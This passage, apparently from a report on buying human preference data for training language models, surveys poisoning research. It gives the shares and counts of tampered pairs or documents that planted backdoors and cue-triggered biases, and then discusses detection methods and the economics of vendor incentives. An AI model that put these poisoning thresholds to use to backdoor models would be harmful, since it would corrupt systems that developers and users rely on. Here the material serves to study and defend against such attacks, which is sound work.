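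Carrying the fault through reinforcement learning into the finished model was harder and required tampering with about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100, though 3% was enough for a fault limited to one topic. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the tamperer also wrote the prompts. They suggest having one person write each prompt and another label the answers to make tampering harder.

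Training directly on the pairs, as DPO does, seems to be less robust than using reinforcement learning. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that planting a backdoor required altering 0.5% of the data with DPO and at least 4% with methods that use reinforcement learning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the data was needed for full effect with DPO in a small model, while even 5% had little effect with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

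Sanderson and colleagues also altered examples in an earlier training stage, in which the model learns to imitate written answers. Amounts of altered data that looked negligible in either stage alone were effective together. A buyer that tests each supplier's data separately could therefore approve two datasets that are dangerous in combination.

Deliberately altered labels affect some models far more than others. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, altered 3% of preference pairs to make 22 models mention a particular company, politician or political topic when a cue was present. Averaged over the four targets, the increase in these mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 80. Larger models were not reliably safer. On prompts without the cue, behaviour usually changed by less than 2%.

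They also varied the share of altered pairs from 0.01% to 5%. According to the fitted curve for one eight-billion-parameter model, each extra percentage point of altered pairs made mentions of the target company about four times as frequent, while altering 0.1% of pairs increased mentions by only about 15%. Very small shares therefore had little effect in this case, although the paper warns that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model.

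A buyer also needs to know whether the harm depends on the share of altered pairs or on their number. If the share matters, a larger dataset dilutes the tampering. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share did not matter in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. About 250 altered documents planted a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number also mattered more than the share when the researchers trained an existing model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples of instructions and answers.

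Souly and colleagues did not test preference data, but Rando and Tramèr did, and their results suggest that the share of altered pairs matters more than the number. Two passes over data with 3% altered pairs gave a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes included more training on altered pairs. This evidence is weak because repeating the same pairs is different from adding new ones. Until someone varies the size of a preference dataset while keeping the number of altered pairs fixed, a cautious buyer should assume that buying more data will not protect against them.

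### Training with and without a vendor's data

A buyer might hope to avoid inspecting labels by testing how they affect a model. In this test, called an ablation, the buyer would train two models the same way, except that only one gets the vendor's pairs, and compare them on new prompts.

The buyer should replace the missing pairs with an equal number from another source. Otherwise, one model has less training data than the other, which can make poor labels look useful. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, models with preference training beat models without it even when 45% of the labels were wrong. A buyer that checks only whether a vendor's data helped could therefore accept labels that are barely better than random.

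Each ablation needs at least two training runs, and usually several more to separate a real difference from luck. If a buyer measures each model's win rate on 1,000 prompts, the choice of prompts can easily make two equally good models differ by four points, and chance in training adds to that. A vendor that supplies all the pairs and lets η slip to 0.8 might lower the win rate by up to seven points, which the buyer has a fair chance of noticing. If the vendor supplies a fifth of the pairs, the drop is little more than one point. A single labeller who supplies 1% of the pairs and guesses every time lowers the win rate by about a third of a point, so the buyer would have almost no chance of finding this person.

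Ablations are therefore better for ranking vendors, as long as the vendors label similar prompts and differ substantially in quality. A cheaper way to compare vendors is to count how many of their labels contradict the scores of an existing reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found contradictions in 20% to 30% of pairs in popular public datasets. But many contradictions are not labelling errors. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels that the researchers had not altered. A buyer can't treat the share of contradictions as an error rate, but a vendor with twice as many as another on similar prompts would deserve a closer look.

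Scores from a reward model trained on the suspect labels can also mislead the buyer about the result. Wu had reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half the labels reversed gave its chosen answers higher scores the more answers it had to choose from, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored those answers no higher than random picks.

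Wu also describes a real failure of this kind. A scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. People found the bug months after release, and only because they inspected the data by hand.

Ablations work worst for faults that show only on rare prompts. If a fault affects one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of including even one. If the fault depends on a secret cue, the test will almost certainly miss it. Tampered data may even seem worth buying. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models improved on a benchmark although 10% of their preference pairs were altered.

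### Tracing a fault to single labels

The most direct way to value one labeller's work would be to retrain the model without it. With as many labellers as NVIDIA had, this would take more than 6,400 training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. The buyer first needs a small set of pairs with labels it trusts. For each training pair i, the method then estimates how the model's error on the trusted set would change if pair i counted slightly more in training:

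influence(i) = −g(trusted) · H⁻¹ · g(i)

Here g(i) is the gradient of the error on pair i, a list of numbers showing how that error changes with each of the model's parameters. The gradient g(trusted) is the same for the trusted set, and H describes how the gradients of the whole training set change as the parameters change. A positive result means that the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set.

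Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large model, so Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an approximation in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They also compressed the gradients, which reduced storage from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes per pair. For their 15,000 training pairs, the total fell from about 2.4 terabytes to less than four gigabytes.

Min and colleagues then planted two biases in Anthropic's data. In one experiment, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Influence functions were better at finding the altered labels than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and several statistical methods for spotting outliers. But the researchers had built a trusted set for each bias, with 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was short and 171 in which it was helpful without flattery.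 A buyer has to suspect a bias before it can build such a set. To detect tampering, it would need trusted examples of the prompts that trigger the fault, and it usually does not know which prompts those are.

The method also raises many false alarms. When people checked 100 pairs it had flagged in the original data, they judged 47 to be mislabelled. Methods that look for suspicious labels during training have similar limits. *PLC-DPO* reversed 20% of labels and scored how suspicious each label looked. A randomly chosen reversed label scored higher than a randomly chosen untouched one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

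A buyer that knows who made each label could average these scores for each person, which would smooth out some of the mistakes. The averages might expose someone who guesses constantly or always prefers the longer answer, but they could also penalise a careful person with unusual tastes. The saboteur who reverses two labels in every hundred would still have a good average.

### What does a buyer need to detect?

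For low effort, the buyer mainly needs to know the average η across a vendor's labellers, because missing one careless person among hundreds does little harm. An average of 0.8 is a sensible alarm threshold, since the buyer is then losing over a third of the labels' value while the model shows little sign of it. The danger to the model itself grows when errors and honest disagreement together approach 40% of the labels.

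An overall error rate can hide labellers' lack of expertise, so buyers need separate rates by subject and difficulty. If a tenth of the pairs need expertise and the labellers guess on all of them, the guesses will make only about 5% of all labels wrong, but the labels on those pairs will carry no information.

When labels have a consistent bias, the buyer needs to find the direction of the errors. If the longer or more flattering answer wins three to five percentage points more or less often than it does with trusted labellers on the same pairs, the difference is already worth investigating. The direction of errors also matters when labellers secretly use a chatbot, because people who copy the same chatbot tend to share its mistakes.

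Tampering is by far the hardest problem for a buyer's checks to catch. In a purchase of 40,000 pairs, 0.5% is 200 pairs. If the effect depends on the number of tampered pairs rather than their share, 200 could still be enough in a purchase of a million, where they would make up only 0.02%. At ten minutes a pair, one person could label all 200 in less than a week.

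## What does the economics of credence goods predict for this market?

A vendor that knows its labels are hard to check has less reason to pay for careful work. Economists have studied the same problem in garages, taxis and dental surgeries, where customers also can't judge what they are buying. They find that customers do much better when sellers are liable for inadequate work. Proof of what the seller did helps less, and competition mainly lowers prices. Repeat business protects customers only if they are likely to notice cheating.

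### How sellers cheat and what can stop them

Dulleck and Kerschbamer start with a customer who has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. The seller finds out what is wrong, provides a treatment and sends a bill. Undertreatment means providing the cheap treatment when the customer needs the expensive one, and overtreatment means providing the expensive treatment when the cheap one would be enough. Overcharging means billing for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

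In labelling, a pair of answers about drug doses may need a doctor, whereas almost anyone can judge two birthday poems. A vendor undertreats if it gives the drug question to someone without medical training, and overtreats if it gives the poems to a doctor at a doctor's rate. It overcharges if it bills a non-expert as a doctor, or bills for three independent judgements when one person made a single careful one. If it bills a non-expert as a doctor on a question that needed a doctor, it both undertreats and overcharges, and the buyer overpays for a label it can't rely on.

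The model has four conditions that bear on whether sellers stay honest:

| Condition | What it means | What it would mean in labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The seller must provide a treatment that fixes the problem | The vendor must supply adequate labels |
| Verifiability | The customer can prove which treatment the seller provided | The buyer can prove who judged each pair, and how many people did |
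| Similar customers | Customers face the same odds of a major problem and value a repair equally | Buyers need experts equally often and value good labels equally |
| Commitment | A customer who gets a diagnosis stays with that seller | A buyer doesn't take the job elsewhere after hearing which labellers it needs |

If customers are similar and committed, the model predicts honest service under either liability or verifiability. Liability works because sellers then charge one price for everything. A vendor that gets $30 for any adequate label gains nothing by using doctors to judge poems, and liability stops it from using non-doctors to judge drug doses.

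When the buyer can verify which kind of labeller did the work, the vendor has no reason to recommend the wrong kind if both are equally profitable. Suppose a general labeller costs the vendor $5 a pair and a doctor costs $25. At prices of $8 and $28, the vendor earns $3 either way. With a 20% markup on each, the prices would be $6 and $30. The vendor would then earn $1 on the general labeller and $5 on the doctor, and would be tempted to recommend doctors for everything.

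With neither safeguard, a seller profits most by providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Customers expect this and will pay only what the cheap treatment is worth to them. If that doesn't cover the seller's costs, trade stops.

The other two conditions clearly fail in labelling, since buyers have different needs and can change vendors. A vendor with market power might then sell buyers with many hard questions a package that uses experts on every pair, even the easy ones. Buyers might also pay for several assessments of the same job before finding a vendor they trust. But they can avoid much of this extra spending by deciding themselves which pairs need experts, as NVIDIA did when it required degrees for scientific questions. They still have to check whether the vendor used those experts and whether the experts paid attention.

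### A market with 936 students

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested the model on 936 students, who played for money. They played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. In every round, a customer had an even chance of needing the expensive treatment. Customers got 10 points from an adequate treatment and nothing from an inadequate one. Sellers posted a price for each treatment. The cheap one cost them 2 points to provide and the expensive one 6. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

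The researchers ran 16 versions of the market, varying whether liability and verifiability applied, whether customers could choose among the four sellers, and whether customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. The table shows results for the eight versions in which customers could not recognise sellers. Undertreatment is the share of customers needing the expensive treatment who got the cheap one. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the students achieved.

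| Safeguard | Trade, one seller | Undertreatment, one seller | Efficiency, one seller | Trade, choice of four | Undertreatment, choice of four | Efficiency, choice of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% | 99% | impossible | 92% |
| Both | 82% | impossible | 81% | 98% | impossible | 88% |

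Theory predicted that customers would not trade with a single seller without safeguards, but they did so 45% of the time. They averaged 1 point a round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by not trading. The amount that AI developers spend on labels is therefore poor evidence that the labels are good. Even without safeguards, 27% of the students acting as sellers provided the right treatment in every round.

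Liability had the large effect that theory predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Sellers' prices partly explain why the prediction failed for verifiability. Sellers would have earned equal profits on the two treatments if their prices had differed by 4 points, but they set such prices only about 4% of the time. They most often charged 6 and 8, which look fair but earn the seller 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. A buyer of labels should be similarly wary of a vendor that charges little extra for experts. If a general labeller costs the vendor $5 and a doctor costs $25, prices of $20 and $30 earn the vendor $15 on the general labeller and only $5 on the doctor.

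Even when sellers earned the same profit on either treatment, they gave the expensive one to 40% of the customers who needed only the cheap one. Later experiments suggest this is partly because some people will hurt a customer who is better off than they are if doing so doesn't reduce their own profit.

In the market without safeguards, letting customers choose among sellers cut the average price paid from about 7.1 to 5.4 points and increased trade, but it didn't reduce undertreatment. Competition clearly raised efficiency only when customers could also verify the treatment, and efficiency was still far below the level that liability achieved without competition. When customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, they trusted them more, but the sellers were no more honest. Without other safeguards, this recognition raised trade with a single seller from 45% to 63%, while undertreatment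 stayed about the same at 56%.

### Liability outside the laboratory

The software in this experiment enforced liability perfectly, because it didn't let a liable seller choose an inadequate treatment. A real buyer has to prove that the work was inadequate and then claim a remedy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that this is hard even for car repairs. A badly repaired car may run for weeks before it fails, and a well-repaired one may fail because its owner neglected it.

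This difficulty is worse for buyers of labels. If a model disappoints, the vendor can blame the developer's training methods, and the developer has an incentive to blame the labels. A single label can't show that the vendor did poor work, because careful people often disagree. A workable contract would have to make the vendor liable for a result measured over a whole batch, such as how often its labels match those of trusted people.

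Such a contract could still be more useful to the buyer than a right to see the vendor's records. The model assumes that the seller knows what it has provided, but a labelling vendor often doesn't know whether its own labellers paid attention. A vendor that has to pay for bad lots has a reason to find out. Records can show that a doctor's account was open for ten minutes, but the doctor may have been watching television or have rented out the account to someone else.

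In a later experiment, *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (2023), Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues studied hidden effort more directly by letting some sellers choose how accurately to diagnose a customer's problem. A diagnosis no better than a coin flip was free, and a perfect one cost 10 points. Solving the problem was worth 150 points to the customer, and a seller who undertreated had to pay the customer 50. A perfect diagnosis was the efficient choice, but sellers bought one only 14% of the time. They typically chose 80% accuracy, and in 18% of cases they paid nothing for diagnosis.

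In the effort model, 80% accuracy corresponds to an η of 0.6, because someone who pays attention to 60% of cases and gets them all right, then guesses on the rest and gets half of those right, is right 80% of the time. The comparison is not exact, because these sellers could avoid the penalty by always providing the expensive treatment, while a labeller has no answer that is always safe. But the result suggests that a penalty for bad outcomes can leave people well short of full effort, even when the extra effort would be small.

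### Taxis, garages and dentists

Researchers have also posed as customers in real markets. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review this work in *Credence goods in the literature*. In one study, researchers took 348 taxi rides in Athens. Drivers made detours about twice as long for passengers who seemed not to know the city as for apparent locals. When passengers also seemed unfamiliar with the fare system, the share of drivers who overcharged them rose from 6% to 22%.

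Sellers also take advantage of customers who are spending someone else's money. Overcharging in Athens taxis rose from 20% to 37% when passengers said their employer would pay. Computer repair shops in Austria charged over 80% more when they heard insurance would cover the bill. A developer's data team spends the company's money too, although it usually has a budget and a manager who wants to see results.

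The evidence on whether competition and reputation help is mixed. A German study found less fraud among garages with more rivals nearby, while a Swiss study found no such effect for dentists. In the Swiss study, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The rate barely changed, from 29% to 27%, when the patient hinted at getting a second opinion. In an American study, car mechanics who expected repeat business charged 37% less for the diagnosis but did not make more honest repairs. They may have competed on the fee because customers could see it.

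Much of the fraud in these studies was overtreatment or overcharging. Undertreatment is riskier for a garage because customers notice when the car still doesn't run. Inadequate labels cause no such obvious breakdown, so a labelling vendor has more to gain from undertreatment than a garage does.

### What does an honest reputation cost?

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that the threat of losing future sales keeps a seller honest only if the profit on those sales is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. A price that just covers the cost of good work is therefore too low, because the seller would give up no profit by losing future sales.

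Shapiro (1980) calculated the extra amount that customers must pay in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working-paper version of an article from 1983. If customers discover cheating by the end of the contract and then leave for good, the lowest price p that keeps the seller honest is

p = c + r × (c − m)

Here c is the cost of good work, m is the cost of the worst work the seller could pass off as good, and r is the interest rate per contract. A seller who cheats earns p − m once, while an honest seller earns the smaller amount p − c on this contract and every later one. At the price in the formula, cheating and honest work are worth the same to the seller.

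Suppose a careful label costs the vendor $10, a careless one costs $2, and r is 10%, so $1.10 from the next contract is worth $1 today. The vendor discounts future income mainly because it might lose the buyer for reasons unrelated to quality, as Scale AI lost Google after the Meta deal. With these numbers, the price needed is $10 + 0.1 × $8, or $10.80.

If the buyer is slow to detect cheating, the vendor can cheat on several contracts before losing the buyer. If it can cheat on n contracts, r in the formula becomes (1 + r)ⁿ − 1. If the buyer instead has a chance d of detecting the cheating on each contract, r becomes r/d.

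| When the buyer discovers cheating | Price needed per label |
|---|---|
| Always, by the end of the first contract | $10.80 |
| Always, but only after four contracts | $13.71 |
| With a 20% chance on each contract | $14.00 |
| With a 5% chance on each contract | $26.00 |

In the last case, the buyer would do better to employ careful labellers itself, even if they cost twice as much as the vendor's. Paying the vendor a premium also won't keep it honest if the premium is too low for the chance of detection. For example, at $14 a label and a 5% chance of detection, cheating is worth twice as much to the vendor as honest work.

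Mistaken accusations also raise the price needed to keep vendors honest, because they make an honest reputation less valuable. Shapiro's formula leaves them out, but the same reasoning applies. If the buyer has a 20% chance of catching a cheat but also drops an honest vendor after one contract in ten, that price rises from $14 to $26. Buyers could easily make this mistake if they judged vendors by whether the model improved, since good labels sometimes fail to help.

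Moderate cheating can be harder to deter than outright fraud. A vendor whose labellers are careless on only a fifth of pairs saves $1.60 a label, compared with $8 for outright fraud. But if this also cuts the chance of detection from 20% to 2%, the price needed to deter cheating rises from $14 to $18.

A buyer can lower the premium by raising the cost of the worst work that would pass. If an entrance exam and basic checks raised the cost of the cheapest label that could pass from $2 to $6, cheating would save the vendor half as much. At a 20% chance of detection, the price needed to deter cheating would fall from $14 to $12.

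All of this applies to vendors that want to make money. The threat of lost sales may do little to stop a single labeller who tampers with the data for some other reason, especially if the vendor can't tell who did it.

### Are AI developers different from car owners?

AI developers seem much better placed than someone whose car has broken down, because they are few, spend heavily, employ experts, and can buy repeatedly from several vendors.

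The buyers' size and repeat custom matter, because a vendor that loses Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta loses far more than a garage that loses one driver, and so has a stronger reason to protect its reputation. But the threat to leave works only if the buyer discovers the cheating. Dulleck and colleagues found that reputation had weak effects in their experiments, where cheating could go unnoticed. They contrast this with earlier experiments, where customers always found out when a seller had cheated them and reputation had large effects. Buying labels is more like the experiments in which cheating could go unnoticed.

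A buyer's expertise helps when it covers what the seller is hiding. An Athenian can recognise a taxi driver's detour, and a developer's programmers can recognise labels from someone who doesn't understand code. But knowing how to train a model doesn't help them check whether an annotator read both pieces of travel advice before choosing one. Expert buyers should therefore expect the least careful labelling where their own staff are least able to check it, such as on matters of taste and in languages or specialist subjects that nobody on the team knows.

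Using several vendors lets a buyer compare their work, but it can backfire if the buyer mainly uses them to push down prices. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which sellers undertreated and overcharged more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. Lower prices made a good reputation less valuable, as Shapiro's formula predicts. A buyer could instead offer every vendor the same price and give more work to those whose labels do best in its checks.

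One version of the 2011 experiment is fairly close to the situation of a developer with several vendors and good records. Customers could choose among four sellers, remember how each had treated them, and prove which treatment they had received. Undertreatment was 36%, compared with 60% when customers had only proof of treatment, but efficiency was still only 46%. When liability replaced proof of treatment, efficiency was 96%. Unlike buyers of labels, the students playing customers could tell from their points after each round whether the treatment had been adequate.

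The prediction that the market will collapse clearly fails for labelling, as it did in the laboratory. Large repeat buyers also make it unlikely that every vendor will cheat whenever it can. But the predictions about undertreatment and price competition still hold for these buyers, because even they can't see how much care went into a label. Liability remains the most promising safeguard, if the buyer can measure the quality of each lot well enough to enforce it.

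## What payment terms make careful labelling worthwhile?

A buyer can't see how carefully a labeller works, but it can pay for results on a test, such as gold questions, which are items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones. Good payment terms make careful work the labeller's best choice even though luck affects the results. The bonus needed to achieve this depends heavily on the pass mark. In the example below, setting the mark one question too low doubles the bonus. Paying for test results can backfire, because people tend to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

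### How a labeller decides

Economists analyse hidden effort with a principal-agent model. The principal (here the buyer) offers a contract, and the agent (the labeller) decides whether to accept it and then how hard to work. The principal sees only a noisy signal of that effort and pays according to the signal. In Liu and colleagues' version for preference data, the labeller picks the effort level η and the buyer checks n of the labels.

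Let E(η) be what effort costs the labeller in time and tiredness, U(pay) the value the labeller puts on the money, and U₀ the value of the labeller's best alternative to the job. A contract aimed at effort η* has to satisfy two constraints:

Participation: average U(pay) at η* − E(η*) ≥ U₀

Incentive: average U(pay) at η* − E(η*) ≥ average U(pay) at η − E(η), for every other η

The participation constraint requires the job to be worth taking, and the incentive constraint requires that no other effort level leave the labeller better off than the one the buyer wants. In this model, a higher flat wage helps only with participation, because a careless labeller gets it too.

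### A bonus for 17 right answers out of 20

Suppose a batch contains 20 gold questions, and the buyer pays a bonus for 17 or more right answers. A careful labeller gets each question right 95% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, so a labeller with effort level η, from 0 for guessing to 1 for full effort, gets each one right with probability 0.5 + 0.45η. The chance of earning the bonus is about 98% at full effort, 70% at η = 0.8 and 0.1% at η = 0.

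Suppose also that full care costs the labeller $50 more than guessing, with each percentage point of effort costing 50 cents. Assume the labeller cares only about average pay. Full care raises the chance of the bonus by about 98 percentage points, so a bonus of about $51 makes it better than guessing.

A labeller who drops from full care (η = 1) to slightly less (η = 0.99) saves 50 cents, and the chance of passing falls by only about 0.48 percentage points. The bonus has to reach about $104 before the expected loss from that drop exceeds 50 cents. With a smaller bonus, the labeller earns more by taking slightly less care.

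The two figures differ because extra effort raises the chance of passing most when the labeller is near the pass mark. At η = 0.76, the labeller gets about 84% of the gold questions right, and one more point of effort raises the chance of passing by 2.2 points. At full effort, the labeller would nearly always pass, so the last point of effort adds little. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as a bell-shaped curve centred near the pass mark.

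With a $51 bonus, the labeller's best choice of η is about 0.95. By the 1/η² rule, 100 such labels are worth at most about 90 careful ones. The buyer could double the bonus to make up the difference, but raising the pass mark would usually be better. The table shows the bonus needed for each purpose at four pass marks.

| Pass mark | Chance that a careful labeller passes | Bonus that deters pure guessing | Bonus that deters the first small slackening |
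|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 99.7% | $50 | $495 |
| 17 of 20 | 98.4% | $51 | $104 |
| 18 of 20 | 92.5% | $54 | $31 |
| 19 of 20 | 73.6% | $68 | $15 |

The buyer has to pay the larger of the two bonuses in each row, so a $54 bonus is enough to get full effort at a mark of 18. But a careful labeller will miss the bonus 7.5% of the time at that mark, compared with 1.6% at a mark of 17. A high mark is also riskier if the buyer has misjudged its questions. If careful labellers get only 90% of them right, about a third will miss a mark of 18.

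The example also assumes that every point of effort costs the same, though each extra point is probably more tiring than the last. If the cost were $50 × η², the last point of effort would cost about a dollar, and the bonus needed for full effort would rise to $208 at a mark of 17 and $62 at a mark of 18.

### One bonus or pay for each right answer?

The buyer could instead pay for every gold question the labeller gets right. Full care raises the average number of right answers from 10 to 19, so paying about $5.56 for each one covers the $50 cost. Extra effort then earns the same reward at every η, and there is no pass mark above which the labeller can ease off. But a labeller who only guesses collects about $56 and a careful one about $106, so the buyer has to cut the base pay to offset these payments.

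Paying for each answer also makes earnings steadier than paying a bonus. The standard deviation of a careful labeller's earnings is about $5 with pay for each answer, $13 with the $104 bonus at a mark of 17, and $14 with the $54 bonus at a mark of 18. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the buyer has to offer a higher average to get them to accept it.

Liu and colleagues compare both kinds of contract with an ideal in which the buyer can observe η. As the number of checks n grows, the buyer's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus, and in proportion to 1/n with pay that is linear in measured quality. They prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall by roughly three quarters with linear pay, but by only a little over half with a bonus.

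*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) explains why a bonus improves so slowly as the buyer adds gold questions. If the labeller's effort were fixed, more gold questions would soon make the test almost perfect. But a labeller who knows the test has become more accurate can safely aim closer to the pass mark and save effort. To keep effort at the target, the buyer must raise the pass mark towards it, so some labellers who meet the target still fail through bad luck.

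These results assume that the labeller can choose any η from 0 to 1, dislikes risk, and finds each extra point of effort at least as hard as the last. They also assume that the checks are independent and equally informative, that the buyer can predict how the labeller will respond, and that the best effort level for the buyer is below 1. The labeller's dislike of risk is essential, because if the labeller cared only about average pay and the buyer could set any base pay, linear pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

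In *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, the worker chooses from a limited number of effort levels. As the data grow, the gap between a pass-or-fail bonus and the ideal then shrinks exponentially, while the gap for linear pay still shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. They recommend a lenient pass mark because, with plenty of data, the main waste comes from failing good workers. They also cite a survey of firms that pay bonuses, in which the most common practice was to give one to at least three quarters of workers.

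The table shows how much the bonus depends on this assumption. If a labeller could only be fully careful or guess every time, a pass mark of 16 and a bonus of $50 would be enough. If the same labeller could slacken a little at a time, that mark would need a bonus of $495. Pasting every pair into a chatbot is roughly an all-or-nothing choice, but a tired or hurried person can slacken gradually, so Liu and colleagues' assumption seems closer to ordinary labelling. Both theories describe what happens as the number of checks becomes large, so a buyer with only 20 gold questions should calculate the chances of passing directly.

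The quality of each check also matters. Liu and colleagues write the chance of passing one check as (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how much the result depends on effort. The information in each check is then

c² / (1 − c²η²)

For the gold questions in the example, c is 0.9. If the buyer instead compares labels with an expert's on ordinary pairs, and two careful people agree 72% of the time, c is only 0.44. With linear pay and η = 0.8, the buyer would need more than seven times as many of these comparisons as gold questions to do equally well.

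### Workers with little to lose

A buyer who offers a large bonus may be able to offset it by lowering the base pay. Suppose the labeller could earn $100 elsewhere in the same hours. Average pay has to be $150 to cover that and the $50 cost of care. With a $51 bonus at a mark of 17, the base would be about $100. With a $104 bonus, the base could fall to about $47, and the buyer would still pay $150 on average.

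If the law, the platform or competition for workers keeps the base at $100, the $104 bonus brings average pay to about $203, and paying for each right answer brings it to about $206. With the $54 bonus at a mark of 18, average pay is still only about $150, so for a buyer that can't lower the base, a stricter test is much cheaper than a bigger reward. Linear pay is much less attractive here, despite its better convergence rate. Frick and colleagues also find that pay contracts approach the ideal more slowly when a high minimum payment leaves the worker with more than the job requires.

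Heavy fines can't make up for infrequent checks, because labellers can't pay them. If guessing saves a labeller $50 and the buyer catches one guesser in 20, the fine would have to be at least $1,000 to deter guessing. The median American data worker in the AWU-CWA survey earned about $435 for a week's paid hours, and a labeller fined $1,000 may simply abandon the account. In practice, the most the buyer can take away is the pay for the batch and the prospect of further work.

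Heavy penalties also drive away honest people. If 1% of careful labellers fail by mistake, a $1,000 fine costs careful labellers an average of $10 each, and anyone who can't afford to lose $1,000 will find other work. Frequent checks with modest penalties cost more to run, but they are more realistic for people on these wages.

### Effort moves to whatever the buyer measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom studied jobs in which the employer can measure some tasks but not others in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect creative thinking. Some might also cheat. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher was caught giving her pupils test answers to improve her own performance rating.

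Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer could reward one of the tasks. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the builder can shift attention freely between the measured and unmeasured parts, that the job is worth nothing without some attention to the unmeasured part, and that the builder willingly does some work for a fixed wage. Under these assumptions, any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's attention to speed.

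Gold questions create a similar problem because they usually have a clear winner. A labeller who sees that two answers are close may conclude that the pair can't be a gold question and guess. If 40% of the pairs are close, a labeller who judges only the other 60% carefully has an overall η of 0.6 but still passes at a mark of 17 about 98% of the time. The buyer then gets guesses on the close pairs, where Wu found that wrong labels do the most damage.

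A fixed wage alone isn't enough to ensure careful labelling. The spam on Scale AI's Google project suggests that some people do very little work unless they have to, so a buyer needs at least a test that people who only guess will fail. But the buyer shouldn't keep raising the bonus for gold questions in the hope of getting better work on the other questions.

Removing rewards for speed may help more. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage one task by weakening the incentives for competing tasks. Paying by the task or by estimated time rewards speed and so penalises slow reading. At $15 an hour, a $50 cost of care could come entirely from three hours and twenty minutes of unpaid reading. If the vendor paid for those hours, the labeller would need a much smaller bonus, but the vendor would have to watch for people who work slowly to collect more pay.

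Buyers can also split the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is best to put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. A buyer could pay bonuses for clear factual comparisons and employ people on steady wages to judge close calls and matters of taste. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research that found a similar split among electronics companies, which tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent representatives elsewhere.

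### What happened when researchers paid for good work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) report the most informative experiments on online workers. They offered 1,000 people on MTurk 50 cents each to find 20 spelling errors in an article. Some could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found. The bonus led people to find 1.3 more errors on average.

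An extra dollar with no conditions had the same effect, which seems to contradict the idea that a flat wage can't improve effort. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers on MTurk always fear rejection, so even a flat payment feels conditional on doing decent work. When the researchers promised to accept the work of anyone who found a single error, workers on the basic rate found 1.5 fewer errors. The performance bonus still cost the employer less, with average pay of $0.97 compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

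The exact pass mark mattered less than one might expect from theory. Marks of 25% and 75% gave similar improvements, though the evidence for 25% was weaker. A mark of 100% gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. The size of the bonus mattered more. Five cents had little or no effect, but across the range that Ho and colleagues tried, people found about 1.4 more errors for each extra dollar. An earlier study of 14 payment schemes may have found little benefit from bonuses because it offered three cents on top of 30.

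Bonuses also improved results on a task in which people looked for differences between pictures, but they did little for copying out handwriting or transcribing speech. Workers already got about 95% of the handwritten words right, which left little room for improvement. They got only about 75% of the spoken words right, but the speakers had heavy accents and workers who spent longer did no better. Ho and colleagues conclude that performance pay works only where extra effort produces better work.

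Judging AI output may fall somewhere in between. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right over six or more ratings. Without help from an AI assistant, their accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance. On the sentences that an AI fact-checker had got wrong, which were also harder for people, it rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a larger gain but only just statistically significant.

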